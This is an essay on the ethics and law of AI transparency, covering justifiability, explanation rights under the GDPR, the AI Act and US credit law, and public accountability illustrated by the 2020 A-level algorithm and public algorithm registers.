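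Some philosophers conclude that every good reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justifiability, the ability to show why a decision is correct. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, discuss a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI, in which one model makes a recommendation that nobody can explain and a second model writes an argument for it. The argument need not match anything the first model did.

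The case of a cancer patient called Hal shows how an argument about a decision can be more useful than an explanation of an AI system's output. The system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, partly because Hal plays badminton. Even if that explanation accurately describes how the system reached its recommendation, it does not help Hal decide. An argument about how chemotherapy would affect the life he wants to lead would be much more useful, even if the system never considered it.

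A defender of reliability might object that a system's argument for its answer adds nothing to its track record. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and argues for its answers. If they disagree, it seems people should follow A. Defenders of justifiability reply that B's argument might reveal a decisive fact that A missed. A's record covers thousands of cases, and this could be one of the few A gets wrong.

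B's argument can justify siding with B over A, but it would have to be very good. Suppose both systems answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree 2,060 times, and A will be right in 1,980 of those cases. When they disagree, a careful reader who accepts 90% of B's arguments when B is right and only 10% when it is wrong will side with B correctly 72 times and wrongly 198 times. B's argument should therefore change the reader's mind only if it contains something the reader can verify, such as an allergy in the patient's notes.

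Lim and colleagues doubt that most people could tell good arguments from bad ones that well, especially when they are ill or under pressure. They compare Justifiable AI to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend every decision. Patients who knew that the rhetorician could defend anything would learn little from another convincing speech. A better second model might defend only good recommendations. But if that model were also good at making predictions, Lim and colleagues ask, why wouldn't the hospital use it to make the recommendations?

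### Does fairness concern the actual reasons?

Suppose a lender's model refuses Black applicants with credit scores below 720 but white applicants only below 660. A second model writes the letters explaining the refusals. A Black applicant with a score of 680 reads that the lender considers any score under 720 too risky, and a white applicant with a score of 650 reads the same about scores under 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the lender applied it to everyone, so each letter gives a respectable justification.

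Defenders of justifiability accept that this lender is unfair, but deny that anyone has to look inside the model to find out. An auditor who compared the letters would see the two thresholds. This works only if the letters are easy to compare. The second model's letters might cite a low credit score for one Black applicant, a recent job change for another and too much debt for a third. No letter would contradict another, so to find the bias, the auditor would have to look for white applicants with similar records whom the lender had accepted.

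The defenders also argue that fairness depends on how the human decision-maker acts. If a banker applies one threshold to everyone and treats the model's output only as a suggestion, a hidden bias in the model does not make the banker's decisions unfair. That seems right as long as the banker applies that single threshold. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters made less effort when their system was more accurate, and a banker who approves every recommendation that comes with a sensible letter is applying the model's two thresholds.

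Even Babic and colleagues allow that the actual reasons for a decision sometimes matter. They note that an appeal court would want to know if a trial judge had taken a bribe, though they treat this as an extreme exception. Racial bias seems to matter no less. The Black applicant with a score of 680 would have received the loan if he had been white, and he can object to that however good the argument for a threshold of 720 is. Fairness therefore concerns the actual reasons, though evidence of them may come from comparing outcomes rather than from explaining the model.

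Babic and colleagues' account of justifiability differs from Justifiable AI. They think people should generally write the justifications, because machines are poor at choosing between competing values. On their account, people need to justify how the use of a system distributes expected benefits and harms. In one of their examples, an algorithm ranks 100 patients for a kidney. The 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, the 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and the algorithm ranks all the white patients first. Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, would gain little from a SHAP explanation. He needs a moral justification for the ranking, and it is hard to imagine one.

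Babic and colleagues consider whether the hospital could defend the order by saying that it had drawn lots. They doubt that a lottery would normally be an acceptable way to allocate kidneys. A fair lottery would also put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom would have good reason to ask whether one had taken place. Justification without transparency is limited in this case, because an appeal to a procedure is only as good as the evidence that somebody followed it.

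### What doctors can learn from a transparent system

Lim and colleagues defend transparency for the people who use AI as well as those it affects. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while an AI system recommends another. Because the system is transparent, the doctor can see that the patient's ethnicity influenced the recommendation. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the system had made a mistake. Lim and colleagues call this process critical engagement.

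If the system were opaque, the doctor could either follow her own judgement, knowing that the system is right more often, or defer to the system without knowing what was wrong with her judgement. Lim and colleagues think that deferring could make her lose some of her integrity. That may be too strong, because doctors often defer to a specialist's opinion or a laboratory test that they could not fully explain, and few people think less of them for it.

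The better argument is that the doctor learns something she can use again. After the first case, she will look for the genetic risk in other patients, even when the system is unavailable. Researchers can learn in the same way. Lim and colleagues cite an AI model that linked creatinine, a substance measured in blood, to the outcomes of an emergency treatment for cardiac arrest. The finding led to a new score for deciding which patients should receive the treatment. An after-the-fact argument from Justifiable AI might have been persuasive without revealing this new link.

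These benefits require an interpretable model or a highly faithful explanation, and doctors must also understand what they are shown. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations did not improve diagnoses by clinicians who did not fully understand their implications. They conclude that hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent systems, but that greater accuracy can outweigh it. In an emergency, the time a doctor takes to engage critically with the system may harm the patient more than the doctor's better understanding helps.

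Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) suggest in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Designers have reason to take that preference into account, since even a system that finds 95% of cancers doesn't help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

### Explaining the decision and not the system

Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision even when they cannot explain the AI that contributed to it. This would rule out many arrangements in which a system recommends a decision and a person merely approves or rejects it. It would still allow opaque AI in other roles, and Buijsman gives three examples:

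- A system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they already know how to interpret.
- In breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examine the scans independently, where two radiologists would normally do so. Either can refer a patient for further tests. In a Swedish trial, this saved work and found more cancers.
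- A health insurer's software approves straightforward claims automatically. Staff review the rest without seeing any AI advice, and can give their own reasons for rejecting a claim.

In all three cases, people can justify a diagnosis or rejection without referring to the AI. Buijsman thinks this also answers Vredenburgh and others who base a right to explanation on people's ability to defend their own interests. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite the problems of reliance and correction, there is no outcome-based argument against it.

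However, the AI still influences who faces which decision. A doctor can explain a sepsis diagnosis from the hospital's tests, but may not be able to explain why the software never suggested another test. The insurer's software might send a larger share of disabled people's claims to staff. Those claimants would wait longer and more of them would face rejection, even if every employee gave an honest and sensible reason. Explaining the rejections would not reveal this disparity. To find it, the insurer would also have to record which claims its software approved automatically and compare outcomes across groups of claimants.

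## What should a person be told about an AI decision made on them?

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a program that rated teachers, to improve its schools. The city used the ratings to help decide whom to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how evaluators could justify using a measure they could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people in the fired teachers' position have a moral right to an explanation. European and American law also give people some rights to an explanation, but the explanations they receive differ from those Vredenburgh's argument calls for.

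### The moral claim

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Anyone who proposes one has to show that it protects an important, widespread interest against a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. Vredenburgh calls the interest here informed self-advocacy. People want to have a say in the rules that govern them, to be able to plan around those rules, and to get mistaken or unfair decisions corrected. They can do little of this if they don't know the rules.

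The interest is strongest where some people have authority over others who cannot realistically leave. A benefits claimant, for example, cannot take her claim to another welfare office, whereas a viewer can simply ignore a streaming service's recommendations. The argument also applies to decisions made without AI. Vredenburgh's first example is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities execute without telling him the charge.

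People need to know the rule and the main reasons for it to dispute a decision or argue for a different rule. To plan, they need to know the rule and what generally produces the result it rewards. The right therefore does not require an account of how a program processed one case. The invented lender that scores applicants on income, debt and years in their job would have to say why it thinks time in a job matters and what tends to help borrowers repay, neither of which a counterfactual explanation provides.

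Knowing the general rule an algorithm follows can be enough for people to correct its mistakes, as an Australian case shows. To find people who had received too much in benefits, the government used an algorithm that assumed they earned their yearly income evenly. If a seasonal worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the algorithm would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no income and properly claimed benefits. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without learning how the algorithm had handled their own case.

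Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of unfairness could replace an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could see a reason to object.

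The hardest objection is that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, while one tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh would require only a general account of the rules, along with free experts to help people use it. Indiana removed this kind of help when it automated welfare decisions. Claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Where a decision imposes serious harm or withholds an entitlement, Vredenburgh would prohibit procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to meet the rules.

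The argument makes a better case for intelligible rules than for rules alone. In Australia, the rule itself was faulty, so publishing it exposed the fault. If a lender's rule is sound but the applicant's file contains someone else's debt, she needs to see the file. Karlan and Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation in a 2025 paper, "No right to an explanation". According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh accepts part of this, granting that an explanation cannot overturn a decision if there is no appeals process and that some explanations would cost too much.

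### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions in some circumstances, for example when a contract requires them or the person consents. The organisation must then let the person get a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

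Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. As *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that it did.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that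 the company had already met its obligation.

CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

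The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. But a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment that counted against CK differed from the favourable result it had told her about.

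The word "actually" rules out a plausible argument for the refusal written afterwards by someone who did not know how the score arose. But the court also suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the ruling, because such a statement can be true and still reveal very little about the procedure. CK would also have trouble checking the explanation, because the court did not adopt the expert's list.

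Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further information as a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret, or because it concerns other people, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much, if any, the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

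### What later courts have required

German courts have had to turn these principles into specific orders. In April 2025, the Bayreuth Regional Court ordered a company to disclose what a woman's credit score would have been without each item of data it used (LG Bayreuth, *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*). If several similar items made no difference one at a time, the company had to disclose the score without all of them. Otherwise, the answer could be misleading. If either of two unpaid bills was enough to ruin a score, removing just one would change nothing, and neither would seem to matter.

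Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question in October 2026, in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. The claimants had received letters with their scores and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, but the two sides disputed how much each type counted. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won its appeals and that a court in Dresden must rehear the cases. But the judges also held that SCHUFA owes people an explanation when a company's decision to accept or reject them as customers depended on its score. SCHUFA must then disclose its rating for each type of data and how much each rating counted, and it cannot refuse with a general claim of business secrecy. The judges added that six regional courts had demanded too much of consumers.

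The judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the rulings set a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model. Vredenburgh's argument supports the complaint in Hubrig's title, because people who want to improve their score before applying for a mortgage need the information before a lender refuses them.

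Companies can also turn down abusive requests. Reed Smith's *Access denied* describes a case in which the CJEU confirmed, in March 2026, that even a person's first request can be abusive. The person had subscribed to a company's newsletter and demanded their data 13 days later. Someone who asks why a lender refused them has a much clearer reason for asking.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap because it covers only solely automated decisions. A bank could try to avoid the requirement by having an employee make the final decision, although a credit score that effectively settles the matter can itself count as the automated decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further, covering decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A person can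 ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if it affects them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems to December 2027. Because the right depends on the system being high-risk, a rejected applicant may be unable to rely on it before then.

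Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found two cases that invoke Article 86 of the EU AI Act and concluded that neither could succeed on that basis yet. In one, a Bulgarian phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer replied that he was entitled to know how the company had calculated them (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). The customer would also have to show that a billing program is a high-risk AI system, which looks difficult.

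The other case raises a more important issue. EU Law Radar reports that the national court asked whether it is enough for an expert to have verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience. I think it should not be. The expert's approval may be good evidence that the result is right, but the person still does not know what the decision was based on, so they have nothing specific to dispute.

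### The older American model

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before machine learning became common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Because the duty is in a statute, a regulator cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance.

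The notices are short. The official commentary on the rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. To identify the main reasons, lenders may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who barely passed. As with the invented lender's two baselines, each comparison can produce a different main reason, so two accurate notices could lead the same applicant to try to change different things.

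| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | US adverse action notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Decisions based on most listed high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes them | Refusals of credit and similar decisions, by people or programs |
| What the person learns | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the organisation used | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
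| Who must act first | The person asks | The person asks | The lender sends the reasons or an offer to provide them |
| Right to a human review | Usually, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | None in the article itself | None in the notice rules |

Vredenburgh thinks that people need to know why a rule is appropriate in order to contest a decision based on it. None of these laws clearly requires that explanation. An American applicant who reads "length of residence" learns which fact counted, but not why the lender thinks it should count.

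### Advice from whoever holds the power

The usual case for counterfactual explanations is that they offer recourse, a way to get a better result next time. For example, an immigration office might tell someone that they would receive a residence permit if they had more money in the bank. People cannot plan their lives if they depend on an opaque bureaucracy whose decisions might upset those plans without warning. Knowing how to get a different decision gives them back some control.

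Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want. But it also gives whoever issues it power over how they live. The recipient does not learn the reasons for the decision or whether the procedure was reliable, so they have to take the advice on trust. Software usually finds only a few of the changes that would alter the decision, and someone has to decide which to mention. If the result matters enough, the person has little choice but to follow the advice.

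Some American authorities use algorithms in child protection to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system listing what parents would have to do to keep their child. The list might include arriving on time for appointments, but also giving up alcohol, getting mental health treatment or moving house. The parents could not ask how moving house would make their child safer. The families would be disproportionately poor, and Pamuk calls the result a form of social control.

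Human officials give parents similar instructions, but Pamuk argues that parents can question an official and plead their case in person, whereas an algorithm's advice is less likely to make sense to them. Compliance can also entrench the algorithm's assumptions. For example, if parents know that the algorithm treats missed appointments as a sign of danger, those who are able to attend will make almost any sacrifice to do so, and the people who still miss appointments will increasingly be those in serious trouble. The algorithm will then look more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.

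The example is imaginary, but the danger seems real. Withholding the advice would not make the parents freer, though, because the authority could take their child either way, and parents who do not know what it wants are even more in its power. Such power comes mainly from controlling something people cannot do without. A lender has less of it if applicants can go elsewhere, and more if every lender uses the same credit bureau.

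Pamuk's criticism is strongest when people receive only a counterfactual, because they are then left to change themselves on the assumption that the decision was right. The invented lender would have accepted the applicant if they had owed about £6,700 less. But if £7,000 of the recorded debt belongs to someone else, the right response is to correct the file, and an applicant who sees only the counterfactual might spend years saving. Similarly, nobody should have advised Australia's seasonal workers to earn their income more evenly. Recourse is worth having, but people should first receive the facts and reasons behind a decision and a chance to dispute them. Pamuk would also require a public justification of the whole system.

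### Can people challenge what they do not understand?

Walmsley tentatively suggests that people should at least be able to challenge a system's output if nobody can explain it. Developers could make a system contestable through reinforcement learning, which trains it to adjust to feedback. Organisations that use the system would also need policies for handling challenges.

One of Walmsley's examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped. Amazon had trained it on the CVs of past applicants and employees, most of them men, and it learned to mark down CVs with words relating to women. Human intervention solved the problem, but Amazon could examine how the tool treated many CVs, while a woman it rejected would have seen only her own result. Defendants have had a similar difficulty with the risk-scoring program COMPAS, since some courts have not let them question it as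 they could a human witness.

The information a person needs to challenge a decision depends on what went wrong. The applicant with someone else's debt on file needs to see the data but not the formula. The seasonal worker needed to know the rule. Kyle Behm needed to know why employers thought a personality test was relevant. A woman who suspects that a recruitment tool discriminates needs to know how it treated other people, which no explanation of her own rejection would reveal. She would need a regulator, or the kind of free advocate that Vredenburgh proposes, to collect results from many applicants.

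An organisation can reduce what people need to know by requiring more of its reviewers. If a reviewer starts from the score and asks the applicant to show what is wrong with it, the applicant needs almost all the information the lender has. If the reviewer decides the case afresh without seeing the score, the applicant mainly needs to know that the lender made a decision and how to challenge it. This is the best argument for Walmsley's proposal. A fresh review costs more, and it works only if the reviewer can overturn the refusal and takes the time to check the facts. The applicant should still get the reviewer's reasons, because otherwise an applicant who is refused again can't tell whether the reviewer reread the file or merely confirmed the score.

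## What must the public see to hold the users of AI to account?

A loan applicant who gets honest reasons and a fresh review learns how the lender treated her, but not how it treats everyone else or who decided what its software should look for. Citizens need this broader information about a government department or a powerful company because they have to judge whether it has the right to use a system at all and whether it uses the system for acceptable ends.

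In March 2025, the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for evidence of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revoked visas within a month and a half. The government neither showed the students its evidence nor explained how it was using AI. If it had told one student which two phrases led it to revoke her visa, other students would have learned what to delete from their accounts, but voters would still not know how the developers had defined support for terrorism, or how many mistaken revocations the government would accept for each real supporter it caught.

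### Why the powerful owe the public an explanation

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that organisations now use AI to govern people, meaning they use it to set and enforce the rules of an institution. A welfare office governs when it uses software to decide who gets benefits, as does a social media company when it uses software to remove posts. People who hold such power must use it for good ends and follow proper procedures. They must also have a right to hold it, which Lazar thinks comes from democratic authorisation. A wise and kind dictator might use power for good ends, but people would still have good reason to overthrow him.

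Lazar derives a "publicity requirement" from the tests of procedure and authority. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them follow the procedures and have the authority. In one example, a town decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter, she cannot tell the constable from a bossy stranger, so the order gives her no reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

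An undercover police officer may be unable to prove their authority, but their superiors can confirm the appointment if a court asks. Nobody can do this for the constables, so the comparison does not show that they have authority they cannot prove. The example therefore supports a duty to be able to explain power when called on, which is what Lazar asks for. Officials need not send every citizen an account of every decision.

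Lazar thinks officials owe this explanation mainly to the political community and only partly to the person they decide about. Suppose a benefits office reaches the right decision about a claimant using a procedure nobody authorised. The claimant may have no complaint, but other citizens do, because officials have used power in their name without their permission.

The public needs to know which rules the system applies, what data it relies on, whether it treats like cases alike, and which people made the choices behind it. It does not need the model's calculations. In the Australian benefits scheme that averaged people's yearly income, knowing the rule was enough to show that the government should not have been applying it. A record of who authorised what could expose less obvious overreach. For example, online platforms can be liable for pirated material unless they remove it promptly,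 so they use software that removes too much. Lazar argues that they are in effect rewriting copyright law without the authority to do so.

Lazar argues that medicine is a special case. A defender of reliability might cite it to show that people prefer accurate decisions to explained ones, but trials can measure whether a treatment works, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A defendant whom a court keeps in jail because of a risk score has no such assurance. Nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime if the judge had released him.

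Some systems, such as search engines, are easier to game once people know how they work. Lazar would have their owners explain them to the public's representatives, as an army explains secret operations to elected overseers. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* similarly separates direct accountability to the public from indirect accountability through auditors. It examined 16 guidelines for the public sector and concluded that the debate needed to be clearer about what auditors are entitled to and what their audits are for. Citizens who cannot inspect a system themselves should at least know who does, what the inspectors may demand and whether the inspectors can publish their findings.

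### Publishing the design

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose a way for the public to judge a system without following its calculations. The owner would publish the system's goal, its translation into a measurable target and its performance, and show that it applies the same system to everyone. Loi and colleagues imagine a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep out terrorists. It would publish:

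- its goals, which are to prevent an attack, avoid disrupting matches and treat spectators fairly;
- the translation of those goals, for example that the software compares faces at the gate with a database, that it counts admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and that fairness means equal error rates across race and gender groups;
- the measured error rates for each group, the data behind them, and the conditions in which the software works badly, such as poor light;
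- proof that the stadium uses the same rules for every spectator.

Each item gives critics something to dispute, such as the decision to count both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose 50,000 innocent fans attend each match, and one terrorist turns up in a thousand matches. A system that stopped one innocent fan in a thousand would make 50,000 mistakes over those matches. Letting everyone in would result in one mistake, so it would be better by the stadium's own measure. A security expert could see from the published design that the measure was wrong, which a fan could not tell from only an explanation of why the software had stopped him.

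Loi and colleagues also argue that if a design is justified and its owner applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including the mistaken ones. Predictions about people will sometimes be wrong, and making an exception for anyone who asked would defeat the system's purpose. They imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but secretly exempts the head physician's son. The exemption wrongs the other patients even though the lottery is fair. For similar reasons, an owner who retrains a model should announce the change and justify it.

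This argument covers only mistakes that come from the limits of prediction. It does not apply when the loan applicant's file contains someone else's debt, because the lender could have avoided that mistake by checking the file. Design publicity therefore cannot replace a person's right to see their data and challenge the decision.

Designers also can't disclose values they don't know they have built in. If an employer asks for software that finds good job candidates, the developers have to decide what "good" means. They might choose sales figures because these are easy to measure, and they could tell anyone who asked what they gave up by ignoring teamwork. But machine-learning systems also find solutions that nobody chose. One program for classifying skin lesions learned that photographs of malignant ones were more likely to include a ruler, and even an honest statement of the developers'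 intentions would not have revealed this.

A public body therefore has to report a system's effects as well as the intentions behind it, and keep checking those effects after people start using the system. Even then, it may miss some effects until outsiders look, as happened with the care-management algorithm.

### Experts between the public and the system

Published information helps citizens only if someone can make sense of it. Pamuk argues that technical disclosure gives citizens too much information, such as the inputs, the model's structure and charts of which factors mattered, and too little of the knowledge needed to interpret it. They then depend on experts to select and translate what matters. Government officials often do not understand their own systems either, so they hire experts from AI companies, sometimes the ones that built the systems. Disclosure meant to give citizens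 power over officials can therefore give these experts power over both citizens and officials.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows how this can happen even when officials are unusually open. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the tool to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe its staff. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting its advice, and one critic argued that the tool discriminated against the poor. Pamuk objects that this debate stayed largely among academics. County officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

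The openness still let researchers test the designers' claims and disagree with them. But more data alone would not have settled what the county should do. If a tool catches more cases of abuse but also leads to more investigations of poor families who have done nothing wrong, somebody has to explain why that trade-off is acceptable.

### Justifying a whole system: the A-level grades of 2020

Allegheny lacked what Pamuk calls a system-level justification. The officials who chose a system would defend it in public, including its purpose, the target they set for it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. They would appeal to values that citizens can argue about, such as fairness or equality. Not everyone has to accept the justification. Legislators, journalists and protesters can reject it and demand that officials change the system or resign.

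Pamuk's main example is the algorithm that replaced A-levels in 2020. A-levels are the exams, usually taken at 18, that decide most university places in England. When they were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator Ofqual had to produce grades without them. Its algorithm used each school's past results, the teachers' ranking of that year's pupils, and the pupils' earlier exam results.

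Suppose a school's history classes of 20 have usually received two As, eight Bs, eight Cs and two Ds. If this year's class of 20 did about as well in their earlier exams as previous classes, the algorithm will give them the same set of grades in order of rank. The pupil in third place gets a B, however good her work is. She would have received an A if her teachers had ranked her one place higher, but moving up would only have taken the A from a classmate. If the whole class had worked harder and stayed in the same order, nobody's grade would have changed.

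Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions for very small classes because those classes had too few past results to give a reliable pattern. The predictions tended to be generous, and private schools benefited more because they often have small classes. Good pupils at large state schools had their grades lowered the most.

Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials might have to justify. Technical disclosures and explanations of single decisions mostly address the first two, while a system-level justification focuses on the other three.

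| What needs justifying | The question in the A-level case |
|---|---|
| The individual decision | Why did this pupil get a B? |
| The rule | How did the algorithm combine past results and rankings? |
| The target | Why did matching earlier years' grades matter more than rewarding a pupil who outperformed her school? |
| The method and its performance | How well did the algorithm reproduce real grades when tested on earlier years? |
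| The effects on society | Which kinds of school gained and which lost? |

Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they expected. The government said it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. This explanation let people connect the losses at state schools to particular officials' choices. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days. The head of Ofqual resigned, and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education left his post.

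Pamuk thinks the case exposes a weakness in Lazar's account. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and in Pamuk's view it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds such as race or sex. It would have passed Lazar's procedural tests, yet the public rejected it for favouring private schools. The criticism is only partly fair, because Lazar treats good ends as a separate test and wants a system's value judgements on public record so that people can object to them. But Lazar relies more on the public to find those objections, whereas Pamuk would require officials to come forward with a defence.

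The A-level case was also unusually favourable to accountability. Pupils across the country got their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. The algorithm did not use machine learning, so nobody had to interpret an inscrutable model. But a welfare algorithm might wrongly refuse benefits to a few people in each town every week, and none of them would know about the others. Somebody would have to collect the cases before the public could see that there was anything to justify.

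### What shaped the choices

The public may sometimes want to know why officials or companies found one choice natural and never considered another. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) proposes a method for studying this in generative AI. The paper defines structural transparency as a systematic analysis of the institutions and organisational decisions that shape a system's values, and of how the system changes those institutions in return.

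The method assumes that institutions such as markets, professions, states and communities differ in what they accept as a good reason. For example, a company that makes a tutoring chatbot might need people to judge which answers are best. It could ask experienced teachers because they know, as professionals, what helps children learn, or hire the cheapest contractor because that makes commercial sense. A description of the finished model might not reveal which it chose, although the choice could affect how the chatbot teaches.

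An analyst would first identify which kinds of reasoning guided such decisions and how they fit together. The analyst would next examine how the system might disrupt other institutions, such as schools, and how organisations respond, and then trace the likely harms. The evidence could come from interviews, observation or company documents. One technique is to count phrases associated with each kind of reasoning, such as "return on investment" for corporate reasoning or "value for money" for market reasoning.

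Word counts are weak evidence when organisations write the documents with an audience in mind. A company can write about fairness on every page and still choose the cheapest contractor. The method also needs trained analysts, so Pamuk's worry about experts applies to it too. It would be most useful to a legislative committee or a journalist who could question the people who made the decisions.

### Seeing without the power to act

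Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Seeing a system may not be enough to understand it, because it may change after someone has inspected it, and its effects may depend on the people and organisations around it, which the code does not show. Even citizens who understand what went wrong may have no way to punish the officials responsible or make them stop.

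Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, describe a political power struggle in which each side uses the word "transparency" for its own purposes. Civil society groups invoke democratic scrutiny to demand regulation, while companies invoke transparent markets to resist it. Many questionable uses of personal data are legal, so exposing them gives a regulator nothing to enforce. They conclude that the debate has not produced institutions through which civil society groups and others with a stake could control how organisations use AI.

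These objections are strong against using disclosure as a substitute for regulation but weaker against disclosure itself, since courts, journalists and legislatures already have power and often lack information. Journalists could expose the racial disparities in COMPAS because they had obtained the scores. A Swedish law of 1766, which Aula and Erkkilä discuss, gave people the right to publish government documents when new printing techniques were helping to widen public debate. Few readers had to study the documents themselves, as long as printers and writers did.

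Attempts to hold the users of AI to account can also make information public. In the Australian benefits case, Lazar reports that a class action brought out damaging facts about the rule behind the debt notices. A public record does not have to contain everything, because a court can demand more, but it has to reveal enough for a lawyer or reporter to know that a system exists, what it is for and whom to question. Someone must also examine that information critically, as Kemper and Kolkman (2019) say in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

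### What public registers have achieved

Several governments have tried to provide such a record through online registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. The Netherlands followed with a national one in December 2022, after its tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Dutch public bodies write their own entries, so the register depends on them to report their algorithms fully and honestly.

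The UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool, in November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, cites the A-level algorithm among the controversies that showed the need for the standard. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts.

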